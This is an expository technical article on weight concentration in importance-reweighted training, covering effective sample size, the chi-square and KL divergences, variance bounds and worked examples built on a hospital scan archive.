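# Weight concentration in importance-reweighted training: effective sample size, variance and limits on how peaked the weights may become

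## What is importance-reweighted training?

Importance-reweighted training is a family of methods for fitting machine-learning models that count some training examples more than others. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its average loss, where the loss measures how badly the model does on one example. Reweighted training multiplies each example's loss by a weight before averaging. An example with weight 2 affects training as much as two copies of it would, and an example with weight 0 has no effect.

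People usually weight training data because it does not resemble the cases on which they will use the model. Suppose a hospital takes 55% of its scans with portable machines and 45% with fixed ones, but its archive keeps every fixed scan and only one portable scan in eleven. The archive then holds 90% fixed scans and 10% portable ones, so a model fitted to it mostly learns to read fixed scans. Each archived portable scan stands for eleven that the hospital took, so the natural remedy is to give it a weight of 11 and each fixed scan a weight of 1.

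These ten weights add up to 20, so the portable scan holds 11/20, or 55%, of the total. That is the right share for portable scans at this hospital, but it all comes from a single scan. If that scan is blurred or mislabelled, so is more than half of the training signal. Weight concentration means that a few examples hold most of the total weight, as one does here.

### The identity behind the weights

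Let q stand for the source distribution, the one that produced the training data, and p for the target distribution, the one that the training ought to serve. Write E_q[f] for the average of a quantity f over examples z from q, and E_p[f] for its average over examples from p. The importance weight of an example is the ratio of its probabilities under the two:

w(z) = p(z) / q(z)

An average over the target distribution then equals a weighted average over the source distribution:

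E_p[f] = Σ p(z) f(z) = Σ q(z) · [p(z) / q(z)] · f(z) = E_q[w f]

The middle step only multiplies and divides by q(z). For continuous data, integrals replace the sums. The only condition is that q(z) must be positive wherever p(z) f(z) is nonzero, because reweighting cannot supply a kind of example that the source never produces.

At the hospital, the weights are 0.45/0.90 = 0.5 for a fixed scan and 0.55/0.10 = 5.5 for a portable one, half the weights of 1 and 11. Setting f = 1 in the identity shows that importance weights average exactly 1 under the source distribution. Their average in a finite sample generally differs from 1, as Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas (2024) point out in *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods*, a textbook on estimation by random sampling.

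The idea is much older than machine learning. In 1952 the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published an estimator for surveys in which some people are more likely than others to enter the sample. It estimates a population total by adding up y_k / π_k over the sample, where y_k is the value for person k and π_k is the probability that the sample includes that person (*Unequal probability sampling*, a teaching chapter). Physicists and statisticians developed importance sampling, which applies the same weighting to computer simulation. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) dates the method's early development as a way to reduce variance to the early 1950s. In that use, the analyst chooses q so that more of the draws land where they matter.

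Leslie Kish's textbook *Survey Sampling* (1965) gave survey researchers a way to express the precision lost to unequal weights as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would be as precise. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces its use in importance sampling to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong. In 2000, Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the weights into model fitting for covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes between training and use but the relation of output to input stays the same. Shimodaira weighted each term of the log-likelihood by the ratio of the two input densities, and showed that this matters when the model is too simple to represent the true relation.

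### The weighted loss and its normalised form

For training, the quantity to average is the loss. With n training examples z_1, …, z_n and model parameters θ, the weighted training loss is

L_w(θ) = (1/n) Σ w_i ℓ(z_i; θ)

where ℓ(z_i; θ) is the loss on example i and w_i its weight. Provided that the weights do not themselves depend on θ, a program may equally well apply them to the gradients, the directions in which each example pushes the parameters.

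Two terms describe how such an estimate can go wrong. Imagine collecting the data many times over and computing the estimate afresh each time. Bias is how far the estimates lie from the truth on average, and variance is how widely they scatter around their own average:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

variance = E[(estimate − E[estimate])²]

The mean squared error of an estimate, its average squared distance from the true value, is its squared bias plus its variance. Under covariate shift, the unweighted loss is a biased estimate of the loss on the target distribution, and density-ratio weights remove that bias, as *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) explains. This holds for any fixed parameters θ, but the parameters that minimise the weighted loss may not be the best ones for the target, because they also fit random variation in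 the sample.

Many methods use normalised weights, which add up to one:

v_i = w_i / (w_1 + … + w_n)

L_v(θ) = Σ v_i ℓ(z_i; θ)

Normalising the weights cancels any factor common to all of them, so weights of 1 and 11 give the same result as 0.5 and 5.5. In the running example, the normalised weights are 0.05 for each fixed scan and 0.55 for the portable one. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) notes that the method therefore works when the analyst knows p only up to a constant factor.

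Normalising the weights biases the estimate, because the estimate becomes a ratio of two random quantities. Suppose someone who knows the weights tries to recover the hospital's portable share, 55%, from ten archive scans. The unnormalised estimate is 55% times the number of portable scans in the draw. It is right on average, although a draw with two portable scans gives an impossible 110%. The normalised estimate for that draw is 73%, and it can never exceed 100%. About 35% of draws contain no portable scans, and both estimates are then zero. The unnormalised estimate is high enough in other draws to offset these zeros, but the normalised estimate is not, so it averages about 41% over all possible draws.

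Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas show that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so its square shrinks faster (as 1/n²) than the variance (as 1/n). For a thousand archive scans, the normalised estimate of the portable share is too low by roughly 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with a typical scatter of 2.6 points. Elvira and colleagues caution that the bias may be far from negligible at low or intermediate sample sizes.

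In training, the sample size n that determines the bias is the number of examples over which the program normalises the weights. Dividing by the total weight of a whole fixed dataset only rescales the loss and doesn't move its minimum. But most large models are trained on small batches. If the program divides by each batch's total weight, the divisor changes from one update to the next, and the bias remains that of a small sample no matter how many batches follow.

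### Where the weights come from

The hospital's case is easy because someone knows how the archive selected its scans. For such cases, *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the weight as P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x), the overall probability of selection divided by the probability of selecting an example with input x. The archive keeps half of all scans, so a fixed scan gets a weight of 0.5/1 = 0.5 and a portable scan gets 0.5/(1/11) = 5.5, as before. The formula requires that selection depend only on the input. If the archive also preferred scans with a certain diagnosis, these weights would not correct for that preference.

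More often the selection probabilities are unknown, and the analyst has only a sample from each distribution. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) describes learning under distribution shift in this setting as the problem of estimating the density ratio p/q from finite data. It considers the case in which the frequencies of the outputs change but the distribution of inputs for each output does not, so the ratio depends only on the output. Standard methods for estimating a ratio include least-squares importance fitting, which minimises the squared difference between the estimated and true ratios, and kernel mean matching, which chooses weights so that the weighted source data match the target's averages for a very large set of functions. Kimura and Hino warn that accuracy falls significantly when the two distributions are far apart. The largest weights also appear in that case, so a very large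 weight may partly reflect estimation error.

In reinforcement learning for language models, the weight is a policy ratio, which is the probability of a response under the current model divided by its probability under the earlier version that generated it.

Some weights follow a rule about which examples deserve attention, rather than a density ratio. The most common rule favours examples that are hard for the model. *DataFlex* (2026), which presents a software framework for selecting and weighting training data during training, describes a method by Sow and colleagues that gives higher-loss examples larger weights and reports faster convergence. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) lists similar methods. Focal loss reduces the weight of easy examples in classification, and MiLe Loss weights each token, a word or piece of a word,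 by the model's uncertainty about it. The paper's own method weights tokens without using the model, by TF-IDF, a statistic that is high for words frequent in one document and rare in the rest of the collection.

The weights can also be learned. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) begin with every weight at 1 and train the model. They then differentiate through the training run to compute how a slight increase in each weight would change the trained model's performance on a small, trusted target dataset. They adjust the weights to improve that performance, set any negative weight to zero, and repeat. To keep the computation manageable, they update the weights several times within a run. They can also compute each weight from features of the example, which lets them weight new data without repeating the optimisation.

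In one experiment, Driss and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores a chatbot's responses by how well people would like them, on about 155,000 human comparisons, with science, mathematics and coding comparisons as the target. The learned weights cut the loss on unseen target data to 0.578, 15% lower than with equal weights. The best method that only kept or dropped examples reached 0.619. Their formulation requires only that no weight be negative, so a few examples could receive most of the total weight.

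Keeping or dropping examples is a form of weighting. *DataFlex* credits Zhao and colleagues with a formula that covers both data selection, where each example's weight is 0 or 1, and data mixing, where all the examples in a domain, such as code or news, share one weight. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) likewise divides the literature into weighting by example and by domain.

### Correction and preference

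Selection probabilities, density ratios and policy ratios all correct a known mismatch. The correct weight in each case is p/q, and moving away from it changes what the training estimates. If the hospital lowers the weight of 11 to 5, the portable scan holds 5/14 of the total weight, about 36%, and the model is now trained for a hospital that takes 36% of its scans with portable machines. This may still be worthwhile if the estimate varies much less. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for methods that raise the density ratio to a power, where the exponent balances the extent of the correction against the variance that large ratios cause. With either method, the hospital accepts some bias, which it can in principle quantify.

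Weights that favour hard examples, rare words or useful data reflect a preference about what the model should learn from. They also imply a target distribution, proportional to w(z) q(z), but nobody chose that distribution as the goal. Limiting these weights replaces one preference with another. Since the weights have no true values to compare against, the sensible test is whether the resulting model does better at its task. The learned weights of Driss and colleagues fall between the two kinds, since they are meant for a definite target dataset but are judged only by performance on it and need not approximate p/q.

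Concentrated weights have the same effect whether they come from a sampling record or from a rule about difficulty. If one example has a weight of 11 and nine others each have a weight of 1, the first example carries 55% of the total weight, so the result depends heavily on it.

### Two measures of mismatch

How uneven the correcting weights must be depends on how far the target lies from the source. One measure of that distance is the chi-square divergence:

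χ²(p‖q) = E_q[(w − 1)²] = E_q[w²] − 1

Because the weights average 1 under the source, this is simply their variance there, as *Convergence rates for optimised adaptive importance samplers* (2019) also notes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average logarithm of the weight under the target distribution:

KL(p‖q) = E_p[log w]

Both divergences are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the hospital, the chi-square divergence is 0.9 × (0.5 − 1)² + 0.1 × (5.5 − 1)² = 2.25. The KL divergence is 0.45 × log 0.5 + 0.55 × log 5.5, or about 0.63 with natural logarithms.

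Large weights raise the chi-square divergence much more than the KL divergence, because the chi-square divergence squares the weights and the KL divergence takes their logarithm. If portable scans made up 1% of the archive instead of 10%, each would need a weight of 55. The KL divergence would roughly triple to about 1.85, while the chi-square divergence would increase about thirteenfold to about 29.5.

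The chi-square divergence also limits the bias of estimates made with normalised weights. For any quantity that stays between −1 and 1, Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas prove that this bias is at most 2(1 + χ²)/n. With a thousand scans from the original archive, the bound is below 0.0065. If portable scans make up 1% of the archive, the bound for a thousand scans rises to 0.061, and bringing it back to its original value would take more than nine thousand scans.

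## How do a few large weights spoil an estimate, and how soon?

Correct importance weights remove the bias of an estimate, but they usually raise its variance. Most of the increase comes from the largest weights, because the variance depends on the squares of the weights.

### The variance of a weighted average

Take n independent examples from the source distribution q, and let f be the quantity to average, such as the loss of a fixed model. The weighted estimate is (1/n) Σ w_i f_i. An average of n independent terms has the variance of a single term divided by n, and a single term w f has mean E_q[w f] = E_p[f]. Therefore

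Var = (1/n) · ( E_q[w² f²] − (E_p[f])² )

Only E_q[w² f²] depends on how the source differs from the target. If f stays between −1 and 1, this term is at most E_q[w²], which equals 1 + χ²(p‖q). It reaches that limit when f is 1 everywhere, in which case the estimate is the average weight and its variance is χ²(p‖q)/n.

For the hospital, where χ² is 2.25, E_q[w²] is 3.25. Portable scans make up a tenth of the archive but contribute 0.1 × 5.5² = 3.025 of that, or 93%. With a thousand archive scans, the unnormalised estimate of the portable share typically scatters by 5.2 percentage points, twice the 2.6 points of the normalised one. Normalising helps here because the large-sample variance becomes E_q[w² (f − E_p[f])²]/n, which depends on how far f is from its target average. An estimate from a thousand scans drawn from the hospital's real mix would scatter by only 1.6 points.

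The effective sample size (ESS) is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The running example, with nine weights of 1 and one of 11, gives 20²/(9 + 121), or about 3.1 examples out of ten. Dividing the ESS by n gives the ESS fraction, which is also the squared average weight divided by the average squared weight. As the sample grows, the average weight tends to 1 and the ESS fraction tends to

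1 / E_q[w²] = 1 / (1 + χ²)

For the hospital this limit is 1/3.25, or 31%. Agapiou and colleagues prove that with normalised weights, the mean squared error is at most 4(1 + χ²)/n for any f between −1 and 1. In a large sample, this bound is roughly 4 divided by the ESS.

### How fast the loss grows

The normal distribution shows how quickly a modest mismatch becomes a severe one. Let the source be N(0,1), with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target N(m,1), the same bell curve moved by m. The ratio of the two densities is

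w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2)

A standard normal variable x satisfies E[exp(tx)] = exp(t²/2). Setting t = 2m gives

E_q[w²] = exp(−m²) · E_q[exp(2mx)] = exp(−m²) · exp(2m²) = exp(m²)

The ESS fraction therefore tends to exp(−m²). At m = 2 that is 1.8%, so ten thousand examples are worth about 183.

As the sample grows, the share of the total weight held by any group of examples approaches that group's probability under the target distribution. When the shift is positive, the weight increases with x, so the heaviest 1% of source examples are those with x above 2.33. A target centred on 2 puts 37% of its probability there, so in a large sample this 1% of examples carries about 37% of the total weight.

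| Shift m | ESS fraction in a large sample | Share of weight on the heaviest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 3% |
| 1 | 37% | 9% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.012% | 75% |

Small shifts in many directions add up to a large one. Suppose each example has ten independent coordinates, and the target moves each of them by 1. The weight is then a product of ten factors. Because the coordinates are independent, the average squared weight is also a product, exp(1)^10, or about 22,000. The ESS fraction is therefore about 0.005%, compared with 37% for a single coordinate. The policy ratio of a language model's response is also a product, with one factor per token.

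Agapiou and colleagues stress that the total difference between the target and the source matters, not the number of coordinates. If the shifts in successive coordinates were 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, their squares would add up to at most 4/3, and the ESS fraction would stay above 26% however many coordinates there were.

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) shows in an experiment how fast the sample size must grow as the target distribution narrows. The task was to infer five unknown numbers from five noisy measurements by drawing guesses from a broad prior distribution and weighting each guess by how well it fitted the measurements. More precise measurements narrow the target, so fewer guesses fit. In theory, 1 + χ² grows as 1/γ⁵, where γ is the scale of the noise. Sanz-Alonso and Wang repeated each setting 400 times and recorded the largest normalised weight.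 When they increased the sample size as 1/γ⁴, that weight moved towards 1 as the noise shrank, so the estimate came to depend on a single guess. When they increased it as 1/γ⁶, the largest weight moved towards 0.

### Exact weights with infinite variance

A target that is wider than the source is more dangerous than one that has merely moved. Keep the source at N(0,1) and let the target be N(0,s²). The weight is

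w(x) = (1/s) · exp( x² (1 − 1/s²) / 2 )

and the average squared weight is the integral of w² times the source density, which is proportional to

exp( x² (1/2 − 1/s²) )

This falls away for large x only if 1/s² is greater than 1/2, so the integral is finite only when s² is below 2. In that range

E_q[w²] = 1 / ( s √(2 − s²) )

which is 1.15 at s² = 1.5, 2.3 at 1.9 and 7.1 at 1.99. From s² = 2 onwards the variance of the weights is infinite, even though every weight is exact and the average weight is still 1. A narrower target causes no such trouble. At s² = 0.25 the average squared weight is 1.5, and no weight exceeds 2.

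With infinite variance, the estimate still converges, but slowly. Agapiou and colleagues cite results showing that the largest normalised weight shrinks to zero as the sample grows, while the ESS grows more slowly than n. Their formula for weights with heavy tails implies that at s² = 3 the ESS grows roughly as the square root of n, so a hundred times as much data gives only about ten times the ESS.

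By the calculation above, the weights have finite variance only if the source's standard deviation is more than 0.71 times the target's. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) reports an experiment with ratios on either side of this threshold. The training and test points came from different mixtures of normal distributions in the plane, and the classifier had to separate points inside a circle from points outside it, using a straight line that touches the circle. At a ratio of 0.75, the weighted classifier learned quickly. At 0.3, its error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points and varied widely over the 40 runs.

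Cortes and colleagues also calculate that when the target is ten times as wide as the source, the most extreme of n points has a weight of order n^0.99. The largest weight therefore grows almost as fast as the sample size, and a few such points determine which model training selects.

### How many examples are enough?

The variance can overstate how many examples are needed, because it may come mainly from examples too rare to appear in any realistic sample. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2018) shows that about exp(KL) examples are needed for the estimate to be close to the truth with high probability, provided that the log weight does not vary much around KL, its average under the target.

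To see why a sample much smaller than exp(KL) is not enough, suppose that n = exp(KL − t) for some sizeable t, and call a weight large if it exceeds a = exp(KL − t/2). Weights average 1 under the source, so at most a fraction 1/a of source examples have large weights, and the chance that the sample contains even one is at most n/a = exp(−t/2). But most examples under the target have log weights near KL, so their weights are large. The sample therefore almost certainly contains no examples of the kind that make up most of the target.

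The unnormalised weights are all tiny, so the estimated probabilities of an event and its opposite can both be close to zero, as Cortes and colleagues point out. Normalising the weights prevents this, but in their example of a large shift, the largest weight then dominates the others.

With n = exp(KL + t) examples, the argument runs the other way. Weights above exp(KL + t/2) carry little of the target's probability, so leaving them out of the calculation changes little. The remaining weights are small enough for ordinary variance arguments. For f between −1 and 1, Chatterjee and Diaconis bound the average absolute error by

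exp(−t/4) + 2 √P_p( log w > KL + t/2 )

where P_p is probability under the target. They prove a similar result for normalised weights. Both lower limits concern the worst choice of f, and a particular f may need fewer examples.

Their binomial example amounts to learning about a biased coin from a fair one. Each sample is a run of 100 flips of a fair coin, and the target is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A run with k heads has weight 1.4^k × 0.6^(100−k). The most common result, 50 heads, has a weight of 0.00016. A run with 70 heads has a weight of about 3,700. The fair coin gives 70 or more heads only once in about 25,000 runs, while the biased coin does so more than half the time.

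The KL divergence here is 8.2, so exp(KL) is about 3,700 runs. The average squared weight is 1.16^100, or about 2.8 million, so a sample size based on the variance would be hundreds of times larger. Neither figure is a reliable guide to the required sample size for this number of flips. The log weight has a standard deviation of 3.9 under the target, and one standard deviation either side of 8.2 gives a range of 77 to 180,000 runs. In 3,700 runs the highest count is typically about 68 heads, and the biased coin exceeds 68 heads 63% of the time, so a sample of that size would still miss most of the target. The exp(KL) rule becomes more precise for longer runs, but only on a logarithmic scale, because the KL divergence grows in proportion to the number of flips while the standard deviation of the log weight grows only as the square root of that number.

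### Why the two sample sizes differ

A short argument links the KL divergence to the ESS. The logarithm curves downwards, so by Jensen's inequality the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

KL = E_p[log w] ≤ log E_p[w] = log E_q[w²] = log(1 + χ²)

The middle equality holds because averaging w under the target is the same as averaging w² under the source. Taking exponentials and inverting,

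population ESS fraction = 1 / (1 + χ²) ≤ exp(−KL)

where "population" means the limit for a large sample. The hospital's KL divergence of 0.63 therefore caps its ESS fraction at 53%, and the actual value is 31%.

A large KL divergence thus guarantees a small ESS fraction, but the ESS fraction can also be small when the KL divergence is small. When the target's variance is twice the source's, the KL divergence is only 0.15, which would allow an ESS fraction of up to 86%, yet the population value is zero. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), on estimating the probabilities of rare events, notes that the gap between exp(KL) and 1 + χ² has no upper limit.

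Choosing the source distribution by minimising the KL divergence can still produce extreme weights. *Efficient and Unbiased Sampling from Boltzmann Distributions via Variance-Tuned Diffusion Models* (2025) compares two ways of tuning a sampler for DW-4, a small simulated particle system. Tuning by the second moment of the weights gave a high effective sample size (ESS) that did not depend on the number of samples. The ESS was lower with KL tuning, and one of the two ESS measures fell as the sample grew, which suggests that larger samples contained increasingly extreme weights.

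The two sample sizes agree when most target examples have similar weights. If the target is a random tenth of the source population, every target example has weight 10, and exp(KL) and 1 + χ² are both 10. Something close to this happens as the measurements in Sanz-Alonso and Wang's problem become more precise. For such cases, they prove that if the sample grows more slowly than 1 + χ² (as a lower power of it), the estimate of some bounded quantity is wrong by a fixed amount with probability approaching 1, whereas if the sample grows faster, the error goes to zero. Their proof requires the variance of the weights under the target to stay below (1 + χ²)². The shifted normal distribution violates that condition once m exceeds about 0.83. For large shifts, the sample size needed is closer to exp(KL) = exp(m²/2), the square root of the exp(m²) that the variance suggests.

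Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, derive both answers from one quantity. They call it integrated coverage, and it equals the target's average of the weight after any weight above M has been replaced by M:

ICov_M = E_p[ min(w, M) ]

When weights are known only up to a constant factor, roughly M/ε examples are enough to estimate their average to within a relative error ε, where M is the level at which ICov_M/M falls to about ε. In the hardest cases, that many are also necessary. The weights are capped at M only in this calculation, not in the estimate itself. The same approach works for weighted averages of other bounded, positive quantities.

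If the chi-square divergence is finite, ICov_M is at most 1 + χ². Setting M = (1 + χ²)/ε is then enough, which gives the familiar requirement of (1 + χ²)/ε² examples. If only the KL divergence is known, the guarantee requires about exp(c · KL/ε)/ε examples, for some constant c. This is far more than Chatterjee and Diaconis's exp(KL), because the ε in the exponent allows for weights whose logarithms vary widely. The number of examples required is finite even when the chi-square divergence is infinite, as long as the source can produce every kind of example in the target.

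Total variation, a common measure of distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Block and Shetty show that limiting it does not guarantee that any finite sample size will give high accuracy, since a total variation of 1% still allows 1% of the target to lie where the source has zero probability. Sanz-Alonso had already found, in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), that total variation gives weaker lower limits on the required sample size than the KL and chi-square divergences do.

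### What this means for a trained model

Everything so far concerns the average of a fixed quantity, but training searches for the model with the lowest weighted loss. Cortes and colleagues bound how far the true loss on the target can exceed the weighted training loss, assuming that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the weights are exact.

Start with a single model chosen before seeing the data, and suppose that no weight exceeds w_max. With probability at least 1 − δ,

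target loss ≤ weighted training loss + 2 w_max log(1/δ) / (3n) + √( 2 (1 + χ²) log(1/δ) / n )

The w_max term accounts for the effect of a single example, which can move the average by up to w_max/n, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The square-root term accounts for the overall scatter of the weighted losses and shrinks more slowly. Since n/(1 + χ²) is the large-sample ESS, the square-root term is as large as it would be with that many equally weighted examples.

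For a thousand scans from the hospital's archive and δ = 0.05, the two terms are 0.011 and 0.140. With equal weights, they would be 0.002 and 0.077. If portable scans made up only 1% of the archive, the terms would rise to 0.11 and 0.43, and the guarantee would be of little use because the loss cannot exceed 1 anyway.

Searching among H candidate models replaces log(1/δ) with log H + log(1/δ) in both terms. With a million candidates and the original archive, the terms grow to 0.06 and 0.33. A larger search is more likely to find a model that fits a few heavily weighted scans by luck, and the search increases both terms more when the weights are concentrated.

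Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error that involves the chi-square term. If the candidates include a model that is wrong on every example, and the sample is large enough relative to w_max, then some candidate's weighted loss differs from its true loss by at least √(χ²/(4n)) with a fixed positive probability. That probability is very small, so the result confirms how the error scales but not how often large errors occur.

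Many weight functions have no maximum. Cosma Shalizi's *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two normal distributions whose means differ by 0.05. They are almost indistinguishable, yet the weight grows without limit in the tail. The very large weights belong to values that almost never occur under either distribution, and 1 + χ² is only 1.0025.

For such cases, Cortes and colleagues need only a finite chi-square divergence. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate model satisfies

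target loss ≤ weighted training loss + 2^(5/4) √(1 + χ²) · [ ( d log(2en/d) + log(4/δ) ) / n ]^(3/8)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms and d is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of candidates is. A more flexible set can fit more of the sample's chance patterns, so it needs more data. The factor √(1 + χ²) again increases the error term when the weights are uneven. Halving the error term takes more than six times as much data, compared with four times for a square-root rate. Part of this slowness comes from the power 3/8, which Shalizi explains is the result of replacing an awkward expression with a simpler one. Cortes and colleagues give a faster but less readable version.

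The constants are too large for planning a real training run. With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and the hospital's weights, a thousand scans give an error term of about 1.6, which guarantees nothing, and reducing it to 0.5 takes about 31,000 scans. Only the dependence on 1 + χ² carries over to practice, and even that assumes exact weights. Shalizi considers estimating the weights as hard as estimating a probability density, which is very hard when examples have many coordinates. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* studies how to estimate weights that have no maximum and then train with the estimates.

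## What does effective sample size measure, and what does it miss?

An effective sample size (ESS) of 50 suggests that a weighted sample is as useful as 50 examples drawn directly from the target distribution. The usual formula, (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i², relies on several approximations, which cause most of its failures.

### From two variances to one formula

Kong's 1992 report compares two estimates of the same average, μ = E_p[f]. The direct estimate averages f over n examples from the target. The weighted estimate uses n examples from the source and normalised weights. The ESS compares their variances:

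ESS = n · Var(direct) / Var(weighted)

If the weighted estimate has four times the variance of the direct one, n weighted examples are worth n/4 direct ones. Usually nobody can compute either variance, so Kong looked for a substitute formula. Elvira and colleagues reconstruct the derivation of the formula from this definition and identify each approximation in it.

The definition of ESS compares variances, but normalised weights give a biased estimate, so a fair comparison would use the mean squared error. Ignoring the bias makes the ESS too high, mainly in small samples.

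Next comes the variance of the weighted estimate. Its error is a ratio:

weighted estimate − μ = Σ w_i (f_i − μ) / Σ w_i

In a large sample the denominator is close to n, because the weights average 1. Treating it as exactly n (a first-order approximation known as the delta method) gives

Var(weighted) ≈ E_q[w² (f − μ)²] / n

One factor of w turns an average over the source into an average over the target, so the numerator equals E_p[w (f − μ)²]. This splits exactly into two parts:

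E_p[w (f − μ)²] = E_p[w] · Var_p[f] + Cov_p(w, (f − μ)²)

The covariance is positive if heavily weighted examples also tend to have values of f far from the average. Kong dropped it. Kong, Liu and Wong acknowledged in 1994 that nothing guarantees this term is negligible, but they liked the fact that f disappears from the result. The direct estimate has variance Var_p[f]/n, so Var_p[f] cancels. Since E_p[w] = E_q[w²] = 1 + Var_q[w], what remains is

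ESS ≈ n / (1 + Var_q[w])

Kong's derivation stops here. To get a formula that needs only the weights in hand, write 1 + Var_q[w] as E_q[w²] / (E_q[w])² and replace both averages with sample averages:

ESS ≈ n · (Σ w_i / n)² / (Σ w_i² / n) = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i² = 1 / Σ v_i²

where v_i are the normalised weights. The earlier steps assumed weights that average 1, whereas this last one allows any common factor. Elvira and colleagues searched without success for a published article containing this step, and found it only in a 2010 blog post by Robert, one of the three. They add that the derivation assumes independent examples from a single source, although people often apply the formula to samples from several.

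### Kish's design effect and the distance from equal weights

Survey statistics reaches the same formula by a shorter route. Suppose that the weights are fixed numbers and the values y_i are independent, with the same mean and the same variance σ². Then

Var( Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i ) = σ² Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)² = σ² / ESS

An equally weighted average would have variance σ²/n. Kish's design effect for unequal weights is the weighted average's variance divided by σ²/n, which is n/ESS. It also equals one plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights (their standard deviation divided by their mean). For the running example, the design effect is 10/3.08 = 3.25.

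This version is exact, but only under strong assumptions. It suits noise unrelated to the weights. If all ten scans carry independent measurement errors of the same size, those errors affect the weighted average exactly as much as they would affect an unweighted average of 3.1 scans. Elvira and colleagues point out, however, that in importance sampling the weights are themselves random and usually depend on the same features as f.

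The formula also has a meaning that requires no assumptions about f. It measures how far the normalised weights are from being equal. Treat the weights v_1, …, v_n as a probability distribution over the examples and compare it with the uniform distribution u, which gives each example 1/n. The chi-square divergence between them is

χ²(v‖u) = Σ (v_i − 1/n)² / (1/n) = n Σ v_i² − 2 Σ v_i + 1

Because the v_i add up to one, the last two terms come to −1, and so

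χ²(v‖u) = n Σ v_i² − 1 = n/ESS − 1

In the running example this is 10 × (0.55² + 9 × 0.05²) − 1 = 2.25. The hospital's true chi-square divergence is also 2.25, because these ten scans happen to match the archive's proportions. The divergence between p and q is fixed, but the one between v and u varies from sample to sample and can never exceed n − 1.

### Entropy and the largest share

Chi-square is only one way to measure the distance from equal weights. Martino, Elvira and Louzada (2016), in *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures*, derive alternatives from other distances. They require any effective sample size to be n when the weights are equal and 1 when one example has all the weight. They also prefer measures that double when the whole dataset is duplicated and each weight is halved.

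Two alternatives are common. The exponential of the entropy, also known as perplexity, is exp(−Σ v_i log v_i). The other is one over the largest share, 1/max v_i. Both belong with the ESS to a single family,

N_r = (Σ v_i^r)^(1/(1−r))

where r = 2 gives the ESS, r approaching 1 gives the exponential of the entropy, and r approaching infinity gives one over the largest share. A higher power makes small shares count for less, so a higher r puts more stress on the heaviest examples.

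| Weights | Exponential of entropy | ESS | One over largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example: one of ten holds 55% | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| One of 1,000 holds half, the others share the rest equally | 63 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Two of 1,000 hold half each | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The second row shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Its entropy-based count of 63 looks safe, although one example controls half of the result. The largest share reveals this, but it is the same in the third row, where 998 examples contribute nothing. The ESS lies between these two measures and also limits the largest share. Since Σ v_i² is at least the square of the largest share, no example can hold more than 1/√ESS of the weight, so an ESS of 100 rules out any share above 10%.

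Martino and colleagues compared these counts with the true ESS, which is based on the actual ratio of variances. They tested them on estimating the mean of a standard normal target using examples from a source with a different mean. With 1,000 examples, the true ESS always lay between one over the largest share and the value from the usual formula. When they varied the sample size with the means 1 or 1.5 standard deviations apart, one over the largest share came closest to the true ESS.

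They also tried both counts in a particle filter, which tracks a hidden quantity with many weighted guesses and occasionally replaces the lightest guesses with copies of the heaviest. The count determines when to do this. For the same number of replacements, the largest-share count gave smaller errors than the ESS.

A threshold set for one count does not apply to another, because the counts can differ widely on the same weights. Martino and colleagues drew sets of 1,000 normalised weights uniformly at random. The ESS averaged 50% of n, the exponential of the entropy 66%, and one over the largest weight 14%.

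### The same weights can suit one quantity and fail another

Dropping the covariance term removed f from the formula, but the true ESS still depends on f. The hospital's archive is simple enough that we can compute both the formula's value and the true ESS. For a large sample, the true ESS fraction is Var_p[f] / E_q[w² (f − μ)²].

| Quantity to estimate | True ESS fraction | Formula |
|---|---|---|
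| Share of portable scans | 36% | 31% |
| A finding equally common in both kinds of scan | 31% | 31% |
| A finding in 20% of portable scans and no fixed ones | 19% | 31% |
| A finding in 20% of fixed scans and no portable ones | 130% | 31% |

The formula is right for the second quantity because the weights are unrelated to f. It overestimates the effective sample size for the third, where all the positive cases are among the few heavily weighted scans. In the last row, a thousand archive scans give an estimate as precise as about 1,300 scans from the hospital's real mix would, because the finding occurs only in fixed scans and the archive has twice the target's proportion of them.

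The shifted normal distribution shows how large the error can become. With source N(0,1) and target N(m,1), w² times the source density equals exp(m²) times the density of N(2m,1). The variance of the weighted estimate of the mean is therefore exp(m²)(1 + m²)/n in a large sample, and the true ESS fraction is exp(−m²)/(1 + m²). The formula leaves out the factor 1 + m², so at m = 2 it gives an ESS of 183 for ten thousand examples when the true ESS is 37. In simulations with 4, 16 and 256 examples, Elvira and colleagues found that the formula overestimated the ESS every time, and by more as the shift grew.

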